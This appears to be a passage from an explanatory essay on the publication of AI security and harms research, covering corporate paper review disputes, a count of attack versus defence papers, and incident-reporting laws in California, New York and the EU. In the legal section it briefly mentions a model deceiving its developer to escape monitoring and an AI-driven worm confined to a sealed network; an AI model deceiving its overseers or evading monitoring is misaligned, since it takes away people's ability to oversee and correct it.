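A company can stop a paper before it reaches a conference. The Partnership on AI lists good reasons for a company to review papers internally. The company may learn about a risk in time to reduce it, avoid causing harm, and show regulators that it took care. But a slow review encourages researchers to avoid it, small organisations may struggle to afford one, and a company can use responsibility as an excuse to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders see only the papers that pass, so they usually can't tell whether a review is working as intended, being avoided, or being misused.

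The best-known dispute began at Google in 2020. Managers asked Timnit Gebru, who helped lead the company's team on ethical AI, to withdraw a paper about the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru objected and left. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, replied that the paper was submitted for review only a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described. The paper appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

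In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One employee said the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a rival, as well as one about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which it feared would look like retaliation. DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said it published them after giving the affected companies a chance to fix the flaws.

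That December, *Wired* reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company became more reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

These accounts come largely from current and former employees, some of them anonymous, and the companies dispute parts of them. They don't show how much research on harms goes unpublished. But the disputed papers were embarrassing or useful to competitors, and none seems to have given attackers instructions. Embarrassment and competition are poor reasons to keep the public from hearing about a danger. A company could help show that it wasn't using safety as a cover for commercial secrecy by having separate reviewers assess a paper's danger and its commercial value,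 and by telling the authors which review had stopped it.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* suggests stronger oversight of AI models that can attack computers, with an institutional board assessing how far the capability might spread before anyone publishes the model. Universities already have boards that protect participants in experiments, but Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said these boards often lack technical expertise.

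### More papers on attacks than defences

Conferences and employers also influence publication through what they reward. In May 2026, Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University argued in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field rewards people for breaking AI systems more than for protecting them.

Zhang took 16 review articles on AI security and privacy and classified the papers they cited. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 to one. Among the security conferences, USENIX Security had 3.5 attack papers for each defence paper, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had three. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading general machine-learning conferences, had slightly more papers on defences. Computer vision conferences had far more papers on attacks, with a ratio of 17 to one at ECCV.

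The totals depend a lot on which reviews Zhang chose. One review of a single type of attack cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while a review of a type of guaranteed protection cited 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. He also looked at other surveys and found an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper. That figure is an average of 15 ratios, so a few lopsided surveys pull it up, and it leaves out a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Adding up the papers in all 16 surveys that report both numbers gives about 1.45 attack papers per defence paper. Attack papers probably do outnumber defence papers, but by less than the 2.15 average suggests.

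Zhang's explanation is persuasive. An attack paper only has to show that one system failed once, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas a defence paper has to show that a method withstands many attacks, including new ones designed to beat it, without making the system slow or useless. If somebody breaks the defence a year later, the paper's reputation suffers, while an attack paper still counts as a discovery after the attack stops working. Defences can also require changes to hardware or products that a university can't make, and companies often keep their own defences private.

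He doesn't want fewer attack papers, and he admits that he hasn't worked out which incentives would produce more defences. He suggests, in general terms, more realistic tests, better routes from research to working products, and institutional support. One existing incentive is the Internet Defense Prize, which Meta funds and USENIX helps award to research with a working prototype that makes the internet safer.

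The main counter-argument is that researchers have to identify threats before they can defend against them, and that defences built too early may be weak or misleading. Zhang accepts this for new subjects, but replies that researchers have studied some attacks for years, such as small changes to an image that make a model misclassify it, and that another paper on such an attack adds less than a better defence would. If the imbalance existed only because the field was young, it should also have shrunk as the field grew, but it widened between 2017 and 2022. It seems to narrow after that, though recent papers are under-represented because reviews take time to cite them.

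Another objection is that the field has enough ideas for defences but too few people turning them into products. This seems right for many software problems, and it weakens the argument that publishing a threat leads to mitigations, because a paper may prompt researchers to propose more defences that nobody installs.

The counts don't refute that argument, because they can't show whether any particular attack paper led to a defence. One good defence can stop many attacks, and a company may fix a flaw without publishing the fix. But the counts weaken the assumption that other researchers will respond to a new attack by trying to stop it, since they may find it easier to publish a better attack. A researcher who expects publication to produce a mitigation should be able to say who would build it and why they would want to. The venue might matter too, because Zhang's figures suggest that the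 audience at a general machine-learning conference publishes more defences than the audience at a security conference.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report some dangers, mainly after something has gone wrong.

| Law | What developers must tell the government | What they must tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | How the largest developers manage catastrophic risks, and basic facts about each new frontier model |
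| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The largest developers' safety frameworks |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models, "without undue delay" | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model |

Governments receive the details of incidents, and the public mostly receives descriptions of how companies intend to prevent them. California lets developers remove information from their public documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, and exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Its emergency services office will publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that no date is set for making the details public.

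Most findings about AI threats fall outside these definitions. California's critical safety incidents are mainly cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The European definition requires that serious harm has happened. Guan and colleagues did not develop the model their worm used, and the worm never left a sealed network or hurt anyone, so none of the three laws would have required them to report it.

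California also bars developers of frontier models from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The protection doesn't cover giving the same information to a journalist or publishing it in a paper. European whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, do protect some people who go public, for instance when they have already told the authorities and nobody has acted, or when the danger to the public is imminent.

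None of these laws governs when a researcher may publish. A university researcher who has found a new kind of voice fraud has no incident to report and no employer's breach to expose. An employee at an AI company may have a legal right to warn the attorney general about a danger but still need the company's permission to publish a paper about it.
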